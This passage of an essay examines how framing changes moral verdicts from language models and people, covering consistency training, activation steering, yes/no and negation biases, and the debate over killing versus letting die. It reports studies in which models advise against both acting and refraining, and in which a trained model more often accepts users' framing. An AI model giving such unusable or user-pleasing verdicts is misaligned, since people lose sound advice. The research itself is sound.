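
Other researchers objected to the task itself. As summarized in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), they argued that choosing from a fixed set of verdicts is the wrong model of moral judgment, because it flattens the variety of human values and leaves out deliberation, in which a new consideration can overturn an earlier conclusion. Delphi could take some new considerations into account. In an example from Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, Delphi judged ignoring a phone call from one's boss to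 be "bad". It gave the same verdict when "during workdays" was added, but found ignoring the call justifiable "if I'm in a meeting". The objection is stronger when a description leaves out such details, because readers then have to imagine why someone ignores the call, and a different wording may suggest a different reason.

A model can reach the headline 90% and still give inconsistent verdicts across wordings. Suppose there are only two possible verdicts, people give the same verdict to both wordings of a case, and the model matches people on 90% of cases under each wording. Its flip rate is zero if it makes its mistakes on the same cases under both wordings, and 20% if it never gets the same case wrong twice.

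### Copying labels and penalizing disagreement

Paraphrase augmentation adds reworded cases to the training data. A person or another language model writes several paraphrases of a case that people have judged. The developer discards those that change the meaning and gives the rest the original label. For example, if people judged it bad to ignore a phone call from the boss, "not picking up when my manager calls" also gets the label "bad". The developer then trains the model on all the versions as if people had judged each of them.

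But people judged only one version. In the basic model, their verdict includes the effect $a_w$ of that wording, so copying the label to the paraphrases copies this effect too. Suppose a dataset contains only the version of the disease problem worded in terms of lives saved, in which 72% of people chose the certain program. If the developer adds paraphrases worded in terms of deaths, augmentation will teach the model that 72% choose it there too, although the real figure was 22%. The model would then give the same verdict in both frames, but that verdict would reflect whichever frame the dataset contained. The developer could detect this by collecting new judgments for a sample of the paraphrases.

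Consistency regularization instead changes the training loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible. Let $f(x)$ be the model's probability that the act in description $x$ is acceptable, $y$ the label people gave it, and $x'$ a paraphrase. One version of the loss is

$$L = \text{average of } \ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda \cdot \text{average of } \big(f(x)-f(x')\big)^2$$

The first term measures how badly the model predicts the labels. $\ell$ is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. The second term penalizes the model for answering paraphrases differently, and the developer chooses its weight $\lambda$.

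If the model's answers to two paraphrases are 0.9 and 0.5, the penalty before weighting is $0.4^2 = 0.16$. For answers of 0.9 and 0.8, it is 0.01. The penalty doesn't require a label, so the developer can also apply it to cases that nobody has judged.

A low penalty doesn't guarantee a low flip rate. The penalty is only 0.01 for answers of 0.55 and 0.45, which favor opposite verdicts, but 0.15 for answers of 0.99 and 0.6, which favor the same one. Developers can replace the squared difference with another measure of disagreement, such as the entropy-based inconsistency from MoralChoice. For answers of 0.9 and 0.5, that measure is about 0.15.

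### How a consistent model can go wrong

A model that gives every case the same answer has a penalty of zero. Labels normally keep training from producing such a model, but a large $\lambda$ can outweigh them. Suppose half of the acts in a dataset are acceptable. For acceptable acts, a model answers 0.9 under one wording and 0.5 under the other, and for unacceptable acts it answers 0.1 and 0.5. If both wordings have labels, the first term is about 0.40. With $\lambda = 2$ the penalty adds 0.32, for a total of 0.72. A model that answers 0.5 to everything has a lower total, 0.69, even though the first model can distinguish acceptable from unacceptable acts under one wording. Training need not produce the constant model, because a model that answers 0.7 for acceptable acts and 0.3 for unacceptable ones under both wordings has a total of only 0.36. The risk is greater when few cases have labels.

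The method also depends on accurate paraphrases, because if one changes a morally relevant detail, the penalty trains the model to ignore that detail. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) rewrote thousands of cases to test how framing affects language models, and some of its examples show how easily this can happen. In one, sacrificing a child could prevent a disaster that "might extinguish human civilization". The rewrite describes the disaster as "certain and absolute" and the sacrifice as the only action that will prevent it. Someone who would sacrifice the child only if extinction were certain and there were no alternative should answer the two versions differently. Yet this rewrite received the maximum score for quality, which included a score for preserving the facts. Another rewrite turns a post with a harmful ideology into a contested idea that raises an open debate,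 although the verdict may depend on whether the post is harmful.

Even with perfect paraphrases, a model's answers can converge on the wrong verdict. Suppose an act is unacceptable but unlabeled, and the model's probability that it is acceptable is 0.9 under one wording and 0.5 under the other. The penalty pulls the two answers together, but they may not meet at the midpoint of 0.7. Models usually compute a probability by passing a score through an S-shaped curve that is flatter near 0 and 1, so training moves a confident answer less than an undecided one. If training adjusted the two scores separately in small steps, the answers would meet at about 0.80, and the model would be wrong under both wordings instead of undecided under one. Labels on similar cases might correct this, but the penalty doesn't indicate which answer is right.

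### Plain paraphrases and value-laden narration

Recent models may already be fairly robust to plain paraphrases. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5 on ten pairs of paraphrased scenarios, with their reasoning modes on and off. Each model gave matching verdicts on nine or ten of the ten pairs in each mode, for a total of 94 out of 100. But with so few pairs, a model that changes its verdict on a quarter of all paraphrases would still have about a 6% chance of matching on all ten. Madur, an independent researcher, wrote the scenarios himself, and no panel checked them.

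Madur also tested changes to details such as a person's race, religion or criminal history, using ten scenarios in three versions each. Without reasoning, models' verdicts differed between versions in one to three of the ten scenarios, and with reasoning they differed in one. Perfect agreement may not be the right target here, because a criminal history is sometimes relevant to what a person deserves.

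Hwang and colleagues tested much stronger rewrites. They took 24,070 cases from existing datasets on moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court decisions and conflicts between social roles, such as a judge's duties and a friend's. One type of rewrite, value-tinted narration, emphasized a value such as security or independence without naming it. Other rewrites stressed the short-term consequences of one option and the long-term consequences of the other, or made one option more vivid.

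In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, plain paraphrases of the scenarios flipped 18.0% to 21.5% of verdicts, and value-tinted narration flipped 36.3% to 47.2%. Across six model families, value-tinted narration flipped 21.3 percentage points more verdicts than paraphrases did. The gap was 8.6 points for the emphasis on time and about zero for vividness. Most of these models are much smaller and older than the ones Madur tested, which may explain why plain paraphrases affected them more.

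The 21 points probably overstate how often value-laden language would flip a verdict in ordinary use. Hwang and colleagues first recorded which option a model chose, then wrote a story that favored the other one. A story slanted toward the model's original choice would presumably flip few verdicts. The paraphrases favored neither option, so comparing them with the stories combines the effect of value-laden language with the effect of always slanting it against the model's choice.

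Some of the gap may also come from changes in content. A language model rated how well each rewrite preserved the facts. Value-tinted narration, which flipped the most verdicts, averaged 4.44 out of 5, while the other two kinds averaged more than 4.9.

### Removing the effect of framing inside the model

Hwang and colleagues also propose a remedy, which they call VALIGN. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it isn't a form of training. It combines an instruction with an adjustment to the model's hidden state, the long list of numbers in which a layer of the network represents the text so far. The procedure has these steps:

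1. Tell the model to step back from the urgency, vividness and emotional pull of a description, and ask what values it bases its decisions on. The hidden state after this question gives a direction $\hat{w}$, which is supposed to represent the model's own values.
2. Give the model the same cases with and without the emphasis on time or vividness, and subtract one hidden state from the other. Find the four directions $\hat{v}_1,\dots,\hat{v}_4$ that account for most of these differences.
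3. For each new case, repeat the instruction, add a multiple of $\hat{w}$ to the hidden state $h$, and remove whatever lies along the four directions:

$$h^* = h + \alpha\hat{w}, \qquad h' = h^* - \sum_{i=1}^{4}(h^*\cdot\hat{v}_i)\,\hat{v}_i$$

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers and framing changed only the first. A calm description of a case gives (3, 4) and an urgent description of the same case gives (5, 4). Removing the first direction turns both into (0, 4), so the rest of the network receives the same input for both. But if the model also represents real urgency along that direction, removing it erases that information too.

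VALIGN reduced the average flip rate from 28.6% to 13.2% in Llama, from 21.9% to 18.2% in Mistral and from 32.3% to 21.1% in Qwen. With value-tinted narration, Llama's flip rate fell from 39.9% to 12.8%, but Mistral's fell only from 36.3% to 31.5%, still well above its rate for plain paraphrases.

The effect on accuracy was mixed. On conflicts between social roles, Qwen's accuracy rose by up to 16.5 points, while Llama's fell by 4.9 to 14.3 points. Mistral's fell by 18.8 points, to 42.1%, under value-tinted narration. Hwang and colleagues suggest that steering a model towards its own values may conflict with the task of judging which obligation is stronger.

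On medical triage, accuracy rose slightly for all three models, but only to between 45.8% and 54.2%, about chance for two options. Llama scored exactly 50.0% on both triage tests. Because the benchmark includes each pair of options in both orders, a model that always gave the same letter would also score 50.0%, with a flip rate of zero. Llama still flipped some verdicts, so it didn't always give the same letter, but its lower flip rate isn't good evidence that it makes better decisions about patients.

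### Consistency without better judgment

Training can also make a model more consistent as a by-product. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues wanted to improve a model's moral judgment by rewarding good arguments. They extracted 185 dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. For 156 of these, a logic program confirmed that a person could fulfill either of two duties but not both. They paired each of the 156 with five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism, to make 780 prompts.

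For each prompt, a small model from the Gemma 4 family wrote eight arguments. The same model then judged which argument was better in each of the 28 pairs, in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Training made an argument more likely if its score was above the average of the other seven, with an adjustment for length. The loss contained no penalty for answering paraphrases differently.

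The model judged 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had written and rated, seeing each pair in both orders. Its preference changed with the order in 29.9% of pairs. When its preference stayed the same, it agreed with the human ratings 78.5% of the time.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then tested the model on the ambiguous scenarios from MoralChoice, on advice posts from ELEPHANT and on a set of 709 fables:

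| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when the options change places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Siding with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepting the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Choosing the right moral for a fable, out of five | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Training more than halved the flips, but the model sided with both narrators almost as often as before. It also accepted the assumptions in users' questions slightly more often, and its accuracy on the fables fell by 3.1 points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.8). It gave more direct advice and used words like "must" and "should" more often.

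Greater decisiveness alone could explain most of the drop in flips, even if the order of the options mattered as much as before. The researchers sampled the answers with some randomness. If each verdict was a single sampled answer, a model that ignored order completely but chose its preferred action 92% of the time would flip in about 15% of pairs, and one that chose it 97% of the time would flip in about 6%.

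The steadiness also didn't extend to the model's other role as a judge of people's arguments, where it changed its preference with the order in 38.5% of pairs after training, up from 29.9% before.

The evidence that moral judgment got worse is weaker than the evidence that it didn't improve. Recognizing the intended moral of a fable is partly a test of reading comprehension. The figures for accepting the user's framing come from the model assessing its own answers. When a larger model assessed the same answers, the rate was 54.3% before training and 58.6% after. The rate rose in both assessments, but the larger model's figures were about ten times as high.

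De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict will use the easiest premise available, which is often the one in the question. They haven't tested this directly, but another of their results is consistent with it. When they gave the untrained model four worked examples chosen to discourage order effects and siding with the narrator, it flipped in only 2.1% of the ambiguous scenarios and sided with both narrators in 26.8% of cases, yet it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts. With four arbitrary examples, it flipped in 4.3% of scenarios and accepted the framing in 81.4% of posts.

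The researchers also trained one version of the model on invented dilemmas instead of literary ones, and another in which training acted on the model's private reasoning as well as its answers. Both were about as steady under reordering as the main version, but they sided with both narrators more often, by 4.6 and 3.7 points respectively. The researchers ran each kind of training only once, on one small model, so these differences could be partly due to chance. Larger models, or models trained with an explicit consistency penalty, might respond differently.

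### Pairs that should agree and pairs that should differ

A developer who trains for consistency should test the model on pairs that deserve the same verdict and on pairs that deserve different ones. In Delphi's phone call example, adding "during workdays" should probably leave the verdict unchanged, while adding "if I'm in a meeting" should change it. Similarly, Discover reports that Delphi's developers don't consider being in a hurry an acceptable excuse for running a red light, but an emergency might be one.

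Some invented results show why both kinds of pair are necessary:

| Model | Same verdict on pairs that should agree | Different verdicts on pairs that should differ |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "acceptable" | 100% | 0% |
| Answers at random | 50% | 50% |
| Before consistency training | 85% | 70% |
| After consistency training | 95% | 40% |

Adding the two percentages and subtracting 100 gives an overall score. The score is 0 for both useless models, 55 for the trained model before consistency training, and 35 after. A developer who looked only at the first column would see an improvement from 85% to 95% and miss the larger loss in the second.

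Pairs that should get the same verdict and pairs that should get different verdicts should have similar numbers of changed words. Otherwise a model could do well by keeping its verdict after small edits and changing it after large ones. The developer also has to check the direction of each change in verdict, because a model that reversed every correct verdict would get the same scores as one that was always right. In the red-light example, the model has to judge running the light more acceptable when there is an emergency. A model could also give both wordings the same wrong verdict, so the pairs that should agree need at least some labels from people who judged both wordings.

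People also have to sort the pairs, preferably with several people working independently and without seeing the model's answers. They will disagree about some pairs, such as the robot and the cyborg. Penalizing the model for giving different verdicts on the two cases in such a pair would teach it one side of the disagreement, so it is better to leave these pairs out of consistency training and report the model's verdicts on them separately.

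## Killing and letting die: a moral distinction or a frame

Philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether killing someone is worse than letting someone die when everything else is equal. Those who think it is accept the doctrine of doing and allowing, which says that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing the same harm. Others think the two are equally bad if they have the same consequences. On the first view, the difference belongs to the moral content $m_c$ of the basic model. On the second, people who judge killing more harshly are responding to a morally irrelevant difference, and a learner should average over it as it would over wording.

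Whether to average over the difference between killing and letting die is a separate question from whether to average over the words "kill" and "save". When Petrinovich and O'Neill varied those words, the act and its outcome stayed the same. But someone who runs a person over has done something different from someone who doesn't stop to help.

### Losses and forgone gains

The philosopher Warren Quinn defended the doctrine with two rescue cases adapted from Philippa Foot. In the first, a rescuer can save either five people from drowning or one person somewhere else. In the second, the rescuer can reach the five only by driving over someone trapped on the road. Quinn thought it permissible to save the five in the first case but not in the second, although saving them would leave five people alive and one dead in both.

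Horowitz (1998), in *Philosophical intuitions and psychological theory*, argued that prospect theory can explain these intuitions without any moral principle. People think of the person on the road as alive, so running him over is a loss. They think of the drowning person as good as dead, so a rescue would be a gain. People generally weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Colombo (2018), in *Doing, Allowing, Gains, and Losses*, gives the example of a survey in which people wanted more money for giving up a knee than for not getting a lost knee back.

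Suppose, as before, that value grows with the square root of the number of lives, and that a loss counts 2.5 times as much as an equal gain. In the first case, saving five is worth 2.24 and saving one is worth 1, so it is better to save the five. In the second, saving five is still worth 2.24 but killing one counts as −2.5, so the total is −0.26 and it is better to do nothing. These are Quinn's two verdicts. But under the same assumptions, it is better to kill one person to save seven than to do nothing, and if losses count only twice as much as gains, it is better to kill one to save five. People who accept the doctrine usually don't change their verdict over such small differences.

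Horowitz's own calculation is different. Dreisbach (2012), in *Impact of Psychological Research on Moral Theory*, reconstructs it with a reference point of one person dead in the first case and one person alive in the second. Saving the five then scores +5 against −3 for the alternative in the first case, and +3 against −4 in the second, so it is the better option both times, by 8 lives and by 7. The smaller gap might explain why the reason to save the five feels weaker when it requires killing someone, but it doesn't explain why Quinn thought that killing was wrong. Horowitz also concedes that prospect theory doesn't assume people can compare the strength of their reasons across different problems.

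### Pulling the two distinctions apart

Frances Kamm, who defends such distinctions, notes in *Intricate ethics* (2007) that Kahneman's work could be used to argue that they reduce to a suspect distinction between losses and forgone gains. She had already examined prospect theory's relevance to ethics in *Moral Intuitions, Cognitive Psychology, and the Harming-Versus-Not-Aiding Distinction* (1998). As Colombo summarizes her argument, a loss is a feature of an outcome, while killing is a way of bringing an outcome about, so neither can be reduced to the other.

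In the disease problem, one of her cases, the disease kills the victims whichever program people choose, and the person choosing only fails to save some of them. In the "saved" version, the 400 deaths look like a denied gain, because everyone was about to die anyway. In the "die" version, they look like an unprevented loss. People's choices change between the versions even though both involve only letting people die. The distinction between losses and gains therefore has an effect separate from any difference between killing and letting die.

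Conversely, an invented case can vary whether someone acts or fails to act while the patient is denied the same gain. A patient will die without a medicine that a courier is bringing, and a thief steals it on the way. If the patient was as good as dead before the medicine arrived, the theft only denies him a gain, and so does a stranger who has a dose to spare and doesn't send it. Most people would probably judge the thief much more harshly than the stranger, but losses and gains don't explain that difference, since both deny the patient the same gain.

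Horowitz could reply that once the courier has set out, people start to think of the patient as someone who will live, so the theft counts as a loss. This is plausible, but a theorist who chooses the reference point after seeing the verdict can explain almost any verdict. The reply therefore needs independent evidence of how people think about the case. Their attitude to risk might provide it, because prospect theory predicts that this attitude differs between losses and gains.

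Even that evidence would not rule out Colombo's explanation. She suggests that people who read "400 people will die" see themselves as doing harm, while people who read "200 people will be saved" see themselves as doing good and allowing some harm as a side effect. Those who read "will die" gamble to avoid doing harm, so her explanation predicts the same choices as prospect theory. On her account, framing changes which acts people classify as doing harm, which then changes their choices. This is possible, but she doesn't test it, and the phrase "will die" doesn't mention anyone doing anything. An experimenter could test it by asking participants whether they thought they would be causing the deaths.

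Kamm thinks careful reflection would correct such a mistake, because nobody in the disease problem intrudes on another person's body or possessions. Colombo objects that this argument relies on a definition of doing harm that philosophers were supposed to derive from their intuitions about cases. Dreisbach objects instead that readers aren't told what the programs are. Some might imagine a vaccine and others a treatment, and the two wordings might encourage different readings, in which case the two groups judged different cases.

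Van Roojen (1999) argues in *Reflective moral equilibrium and psychological theory* that Horowitz's argument fails because it misconstrues the role of reflection. People don't accept the doctrine just because they react differently to two stories. They also consider whether the difference between the stories should matter, and revise their judgments if they decide it shouldn't. Explaining the first reaction therefore doesn't automatically discredit the judgment that survives reflection, and might even support it. Someone who learns that they care more about losses than gains may conclude that it really is worse to take a life from a person who would have kept it.

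Before a learner averages over the difference between killing and letting die, someone would have to find pairs of cases that differ in this respect but not in losses and gains, and show that people judge the two cases alike. Colombo notes that such pairs are hard to construct. Someone would also have to show that caring more about losses than gains is a mistake, which is a moral claim, not a psychological one.

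Defenders of the distinction need such pairs to produce different verdicts, and a reason to think those verdicts track something important. They also need people to classify an act consistently as killing or letting die, however it is described. Colombo thinks people do this in clear cases but not in borderline ones like the disease problem. If so, a learner might trust the distinction for drownings but not for vaccination programs.

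### Three tests for mere framing

The strictest test for mere framing is logical equivalence. Two descriptions are equivalent if neither can be true without the other, so different verdicts on them can't be responses to different stated facts. By this test, the difference between killing and letting die is not mere framing, but neither is a difference in the color of the victim's shirt, and nobody wants to keep the shirt's effect on moral verdicts. The test therefore excludes too little. It can also exclude too much, since the sentences about boys and girls in mathematics are equivalent but give readers different evidence.

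A second test is whether people endorse the difference after seeing both versions. The best example in *Can We Trust Our Intuitions?* (Voorhoeve, 2009), an interview with Kahneman, is a man who is shot in the arm during a robbery. Some participants read that he was in his usual grocery store, and others that he was in an unfamiliar one because his usual store was closed. The median compensation the two groups awarded differed by $100,000. The unfamiliar store makes the story more poignant because it is easy to imagine him shopping elsewhere. But people don't regard this as a good reason to pay him more, so a learner can safely treat the effect as a nuisance.

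Other cases are harder to settle. Kahneman finds pushing a man in front of a train deeply repugnant, but he can't think of a sensible rule behind the intuition and doesn't believe one could be invented. Voorhoeve suggests that it is wrong to use someone as a means, and predicts that people would still object if a trapdoor dropped the man onto the track. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's ratings of the drop case suggest that Voorhoeve is right about people's reactions, but Kahneman doubts that the difference matters morally. Both men have considered the two cases side by side and still disagree about whether to endorse the difference.

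The comparison can also change the judgment. In a study Kahneman describes, people chose different punishments for business fraud when they considered it alone than when they compared it with bodily injury. Considered alone, a bad fraud stood out from other frauds, but it seemed less serious next to an injury. Kahneman thinks the comparison gives people a better chance of being consistent, but he points out that in everyday life people meet moral problems one at a time.

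It is also unclear whether people know why they endorse a difference. Kahneman's example is a man told under hypnosis to open a window when someone claps. He opens it and says he did so because the room felt warm. Voorhoeve replies that this shows only that people are sometimes wrong about their reasons, and that philosophers check a proposed reason against other cases. Those checks are a safeguard, but they also rely on intuitions.

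The philosopher John Broome proposed a third test, which counts two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. In his example, Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, which completes a cycle. Maurice can defend himself by saying that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering but not when it is Rome. Broome's test lets him count the two cases of staying at home as different outcomes only if it can be rational to care about that difference. Without a test like this, anyone could excuse any inconsistency by describing the outcomes more finely.

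The rule works well for shirts and grocery stores. Applying it to killing and letting die requires the learner to decide whether it can be rational to prefer that a person die because nobody came rather than because a rescuer ran him over. Defenders of the doctrine will say that it can, at least for the rescuer, and some of their opponents will disagree, so the learner would have to settle the moral dispute before applying the rule.

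### Frames that bring reasons into view

All three tests assume that a difference in framing alone shouldn't change the verdict. José Luis Bermúdez disagrees, arguing that it can be rational to value the same outcome differently under two descriptions, even for someone who knows that both describe it. One of his examples is Agamemnon, who must sacrifice his daughter before the Greek fleet can sail to Troy. Agamemnon prefers obeying the goddess Artemis to failing his fleet, and prefers failing his fleet to murdering his daughter. He also knows that obeying Artemis and murdering his daughter are the same act. According to Bermúdez, each description draws attention to real reasons, and Agamemnon may understand his situation better by moving between them than by sticking to one.

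Critics can accept that frames draw attention to reasons without accepting the conflicting preferences. Once Agamemnon has seen his duties as a king and as a father, he can weigh them and form one preference. If he can't, his preferences are incomplete, which is what McKenzie and colleagues suspected in the disease problem. Critics can also object that "murder" isn't a neutral redescription, since it already implies that the act is wrong.

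If the critics are right, a learner should show people both descriptions and use the judgment they reach afterwards. If Bermúdez is right, that judgment may have no more authority than the earlier ones, and the average of Agamemnon's two verdicts would describe neither his duty to the fleet nor his duty to his daughter. In both cases, it seems worth recording the reasons people gave under each description, because the average leaves them out.

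### Omissions and the word "no" in language models

In 2025 Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave several language models and a representative sample of Americans the same moral dilemmas. The models favored inaction more strongly than people did, which could reflect a moral view. Unlike people, most of the models also tended to answer "no", so their advice changed when the question asked about refraining instead of acting. This second tendency is clearly an artifact. The researchers traced both tendencies to the training that turns a model into a chatbot.

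Suppose a model answers "no" 90% of the time when asked whether a doctor should act and 40% of the time when asked whether she should refrain. It favors refraining in 90% of its answers to the first question and 60% of its answers to the second. The average, 75%, estimates its preference for omission. The 15-point difference between each figure and the average estimates its tendency to say "no".

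Cheung and her colleagues call both tendencies biases, but their case is much stronger for the second. The doctor has to do one or the other, so a model that advises against both gives her no usable advice. A preference for omission may be a bias too, but it also roughly matches the doctrine of doing and allowing when acting would harm someone.

The tendency to say "no" turns out to have several parts. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families in 23 configurations, with about 1.35 million answers in total. The question was whether the model approved or opposed a course of action, and either "yes" or "no" appeared first in the list of answers. For each printed order, let $d$ be the probability that the model endorses the action when "yes" endorses it, minus the probability when "no" does. Then

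$$\text{position effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_{\text{yes first}} - d_{\text{no first}}), \qquad \text{word effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_{\text{yes first}} + d_{\text{no first}})$$

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, $d$ was −0.91 with "yes" first, the largest gap in the study, though Huang could use only some of this model's answers. The word effect was −0.70 and the position effect −0.21, so the model tended to choose "no" and whichever answer came last. With "no" first, the two effects partly canceled and $d$ was −0.49.

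"Yes" is both a word and an affirmative verdict. To separate the two, Huang replaced the words with the letters A and B and gave each letter each meaning equally often. GPT-5.6-Luna, with reasoning turned off, had a word effect of only −0.03 in the first test. With the letters, it was 42 percentage points more likely to endorse an action when endorsing it was the affirmative verdict (95% confidence interval 27 to 58). The effect persisted with other labels. For Sonnet 4.5, the difference was 4 points, not distinguishable from zero.

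Huang concludes that Luna's bias toward affirmative verdicts was hidden in the yes-no questions. This needs an explanation, because "yes" is also affirmative, so the bias should have increased the word effect. If the effects add up, Luna must have had a bias against the word "yes" about as strong as its bias toward affirmative verdicts. Alternatively, the bias toward affirmative verdicts may appear only when the answers are arbitrary labels. The published effects don't distinguish these explanations.

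A model can also look robust because it has a strong opinion. Huang fits the answers with

$$p_{\pm} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right)$$

where $\theta$ is the model's stance on the dilemma, $m$ is the pull of the framing and $s$ is how gradually the model moves from one verdict to the other. $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Take $m = 0.2$ and $s = 0.1$. If the stance is 0.8, the model endorses the action more than 99% of the time under both framings. If the stance is 0.1, it endorses the action 95% of the time under one and 27% under the other. A learner who tested only easy cases would conclude that framing has no effect.

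The stance itself seems fairly easy to measure. Huang estimated it in two ways, from numerical ratings on 24 differently worded scales and from decisions the models stated in their own words, which another model classified. The typical correlation between the two methods was 0.87. Averaging the yes-no answers over both questions and both printed orders gave similar results. The comparison covers only 18 dilemmas, but it suggests that a learner can remove the effects of wording and position without losing the model's opinion.

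These methods can't show whether the opinion that killing is worse than letting die is itself a bias, because a model that consistently judges killing to be worse will do so on all 24 scales and in its own words.

### Questions with "not" in them

Negation seems like an ideal test of framing, because logic seems to determine which answers are consistent. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) asked 16 models to agree or disagree with statements such as "They should X" and "They should not X" about 14 dilemmas, 30 times each. Disagreement with "should not" counted as support for the action. On this measure, four small open-weight models supported the action 24% of the time when the statement was affirmative and 77% when it was negative. The commercial models were mostly more stable, but agreement between models fell from 73% with the affirmative statement to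 59% with the negative one.

The small models therefore disagreed with about three quarters of the statements, both with and without the word "not". This resembles the tendency to answer "no" that Cheung and her colleagues found, and a model could show it even if it ignored the statements.

These answers could still be coherent. No one can consistently agree both that a person should do something and that the person shouldn't, but someone who thinks the act is optional, neither required nor forbidden, can disagree with both statements. The doctor has to either act or refrain, but she may have no duty to do one rather than the other. For the small models to be coherent, they would have had to treat the action as optional 53% of the time. Elkins and Chun acknowledge this possibility but think it made no difference, because human coders found an explicit judgment of this kind in only one of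 198 responses. That makes a coherent explanation unlikely, although a model that has to choose between "agree" and "disagree" has little reason to say that the action is optional.

The coders also found that the measure overcounted real endorsements by 38%, and that the reasoning contradicted the decision in 13% of the responses. According to Elkins and Chun, the instability was real but smaller than it appears from the percentages.

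Elkins and Chun's companion audit, *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), covers 23 models and 39,975 decisions. It treats four sentence patterns as logically equivalent and reports an average gap of 52 percentage points between the patterns with the most and least support. But one pattern says that people should pursue a goal "even if" it requires the action. A person can agree that a nurse should protect a patient even if it means lying, and still deny that the nurse should lie, because there may be another way to protect the patient. Elkins and Chun say in their other audit that such patterns change more than the polarity. Some of the 52 points may therefore be a reasonable response to a different claim.

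### The same verdicts from different values

In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that the difficulty is general. They described an agent by its values and by how it turns them into choices, possibly with biases. Many combinations of the two produce exactly the same behavior. For example, an agent that pursues its goals perfectly behaves just like one that has the opposite goals and always does the worst thing for them. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because some absurd combinations are about as simple as any reasonable one.

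Suppose people rate an act of killing at 8 out of 10 for wrongness and an otherwise similar case of letting die at 5. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | What people value (killing / letting die) | Bias (killing / letting die) | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| They value the two differently, without bias | 8 / 5 | 0 / 0 | 8 / 5 |
| They value them alike, but judge killing too harshly | 5 / 5 | +3 / 0 | 8 / 5 |
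| They value them alike, but judge letting die too leniently | 8 / 8 | 0 / −3 | 8 / 5 |

If the first explanation is correct, an AI system should be more reluctant to kill than to let someone die. If the second is correct, it should treat killing as less serious than people's ratings suggest. If the third is correct, it should treat failing to rescue someone as seriously as killing.

More ratings of the same kind wouldn't help, because a learner can add any number to the value of a case and subtract it from the bias without changing the predicted rating. Confidence ratings, reaction times or brain scans might provide clues, but the learner would still need to assume which of them indicate a mistake.

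Answers alone can't show that even the tendency to say "no" is morally irrelevant. An experimenter can change the word while keeping the act the same, but this only shows that the word has an effect. The answers would also fit the claim that the model values saying "no". People reject that claim because they were confident, before seeing any answers, that the word has no moral importance. They have no similar agreement about whether the difference between killing and letting die matters morally.

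A learner could ask people directly which differences should matter. Their answers would be useful, but they are judgments too and may depend on presentation, as philosophers' support for the doctrine of double effect did in one of Schwitzgebel and Cushman's two studies. The learner couldn't tell from the answers alone which presentation to trust.

The list of changes that shouldn't affect a verdict is therefore a moral input, which someone has to supply and defend. Printed order and the choice between "yes" and "no" can be included without much controversy. Where people disagree about whether a change matters, as they do with killing and letting die, the learner should report the two ratings separately instead of averaging them.

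## Kidney allocation and Schelling's tax question: when the verdict still depends on the frame

People may give different verdicts on the same two patients when their descriptions switch sides of the screen, though no one thinks position affects a patient's claim to a kidney. A learner then needs a way to interpret the changes.

### Judging the same patients ten times

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients in each. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, but which patient was on which side and the order of their features were shuffled. The results cover 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

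In one pair, Patient A would gain 10 years of life, has an elderly dependent, has waited five years and is underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependents, has waited three years, is obese and could work longer hours after the transplant. Participants chose A 52.9% of the time. On average, each participant made their more frequent choice 86.4% of the time. For pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, this figure was at least 99%.

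Boerstler and colleagues put the instability in controversial cases at 10 to 18%, but the averages for the four pairs that actually divided participants were only 10 to 14%. These figures are lower than the flip rate would be, because they measure how often participants depart from their usual choice. Someone who does so 14% of the time gives different answers on two randomly chosen occasions about 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86).

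Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. Participants in the larger study had to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time on the repeated pairs. They also took longer when they departed from their usual choice. For the pair described above, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual choice.

Answers changed more often when the choice was hard, just as language models flipped most often on forum disputes where the blame was unclear. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature and used those weights to score the patients. In controversial cases, the rank correlation between the stability of answers and the gap between the two patients' scores was 0.54. This measure is slightly circular, because the estimates also used the repeated pairs, and inconsistent answers make the estimated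 scores closer.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by estimating the weights only from pairs that didn't repeat, and found the same association. They studied 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, 6 to 20% of answers to a repeated pair departed from the person's usual choice, and people departed from it more often when each patient had several features in their favor.

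Random noise of constant size would also change more answers in close calls, so the association between instability and difficulty doesn't establish Keswani and colleagues' inference that the instability is not just random noise. If a person's error in comparing two patients follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, they pick the lower-scoring patient 2% of the time when the true scores are 2 apart, but 31% of the time when they are 0.5 apart.

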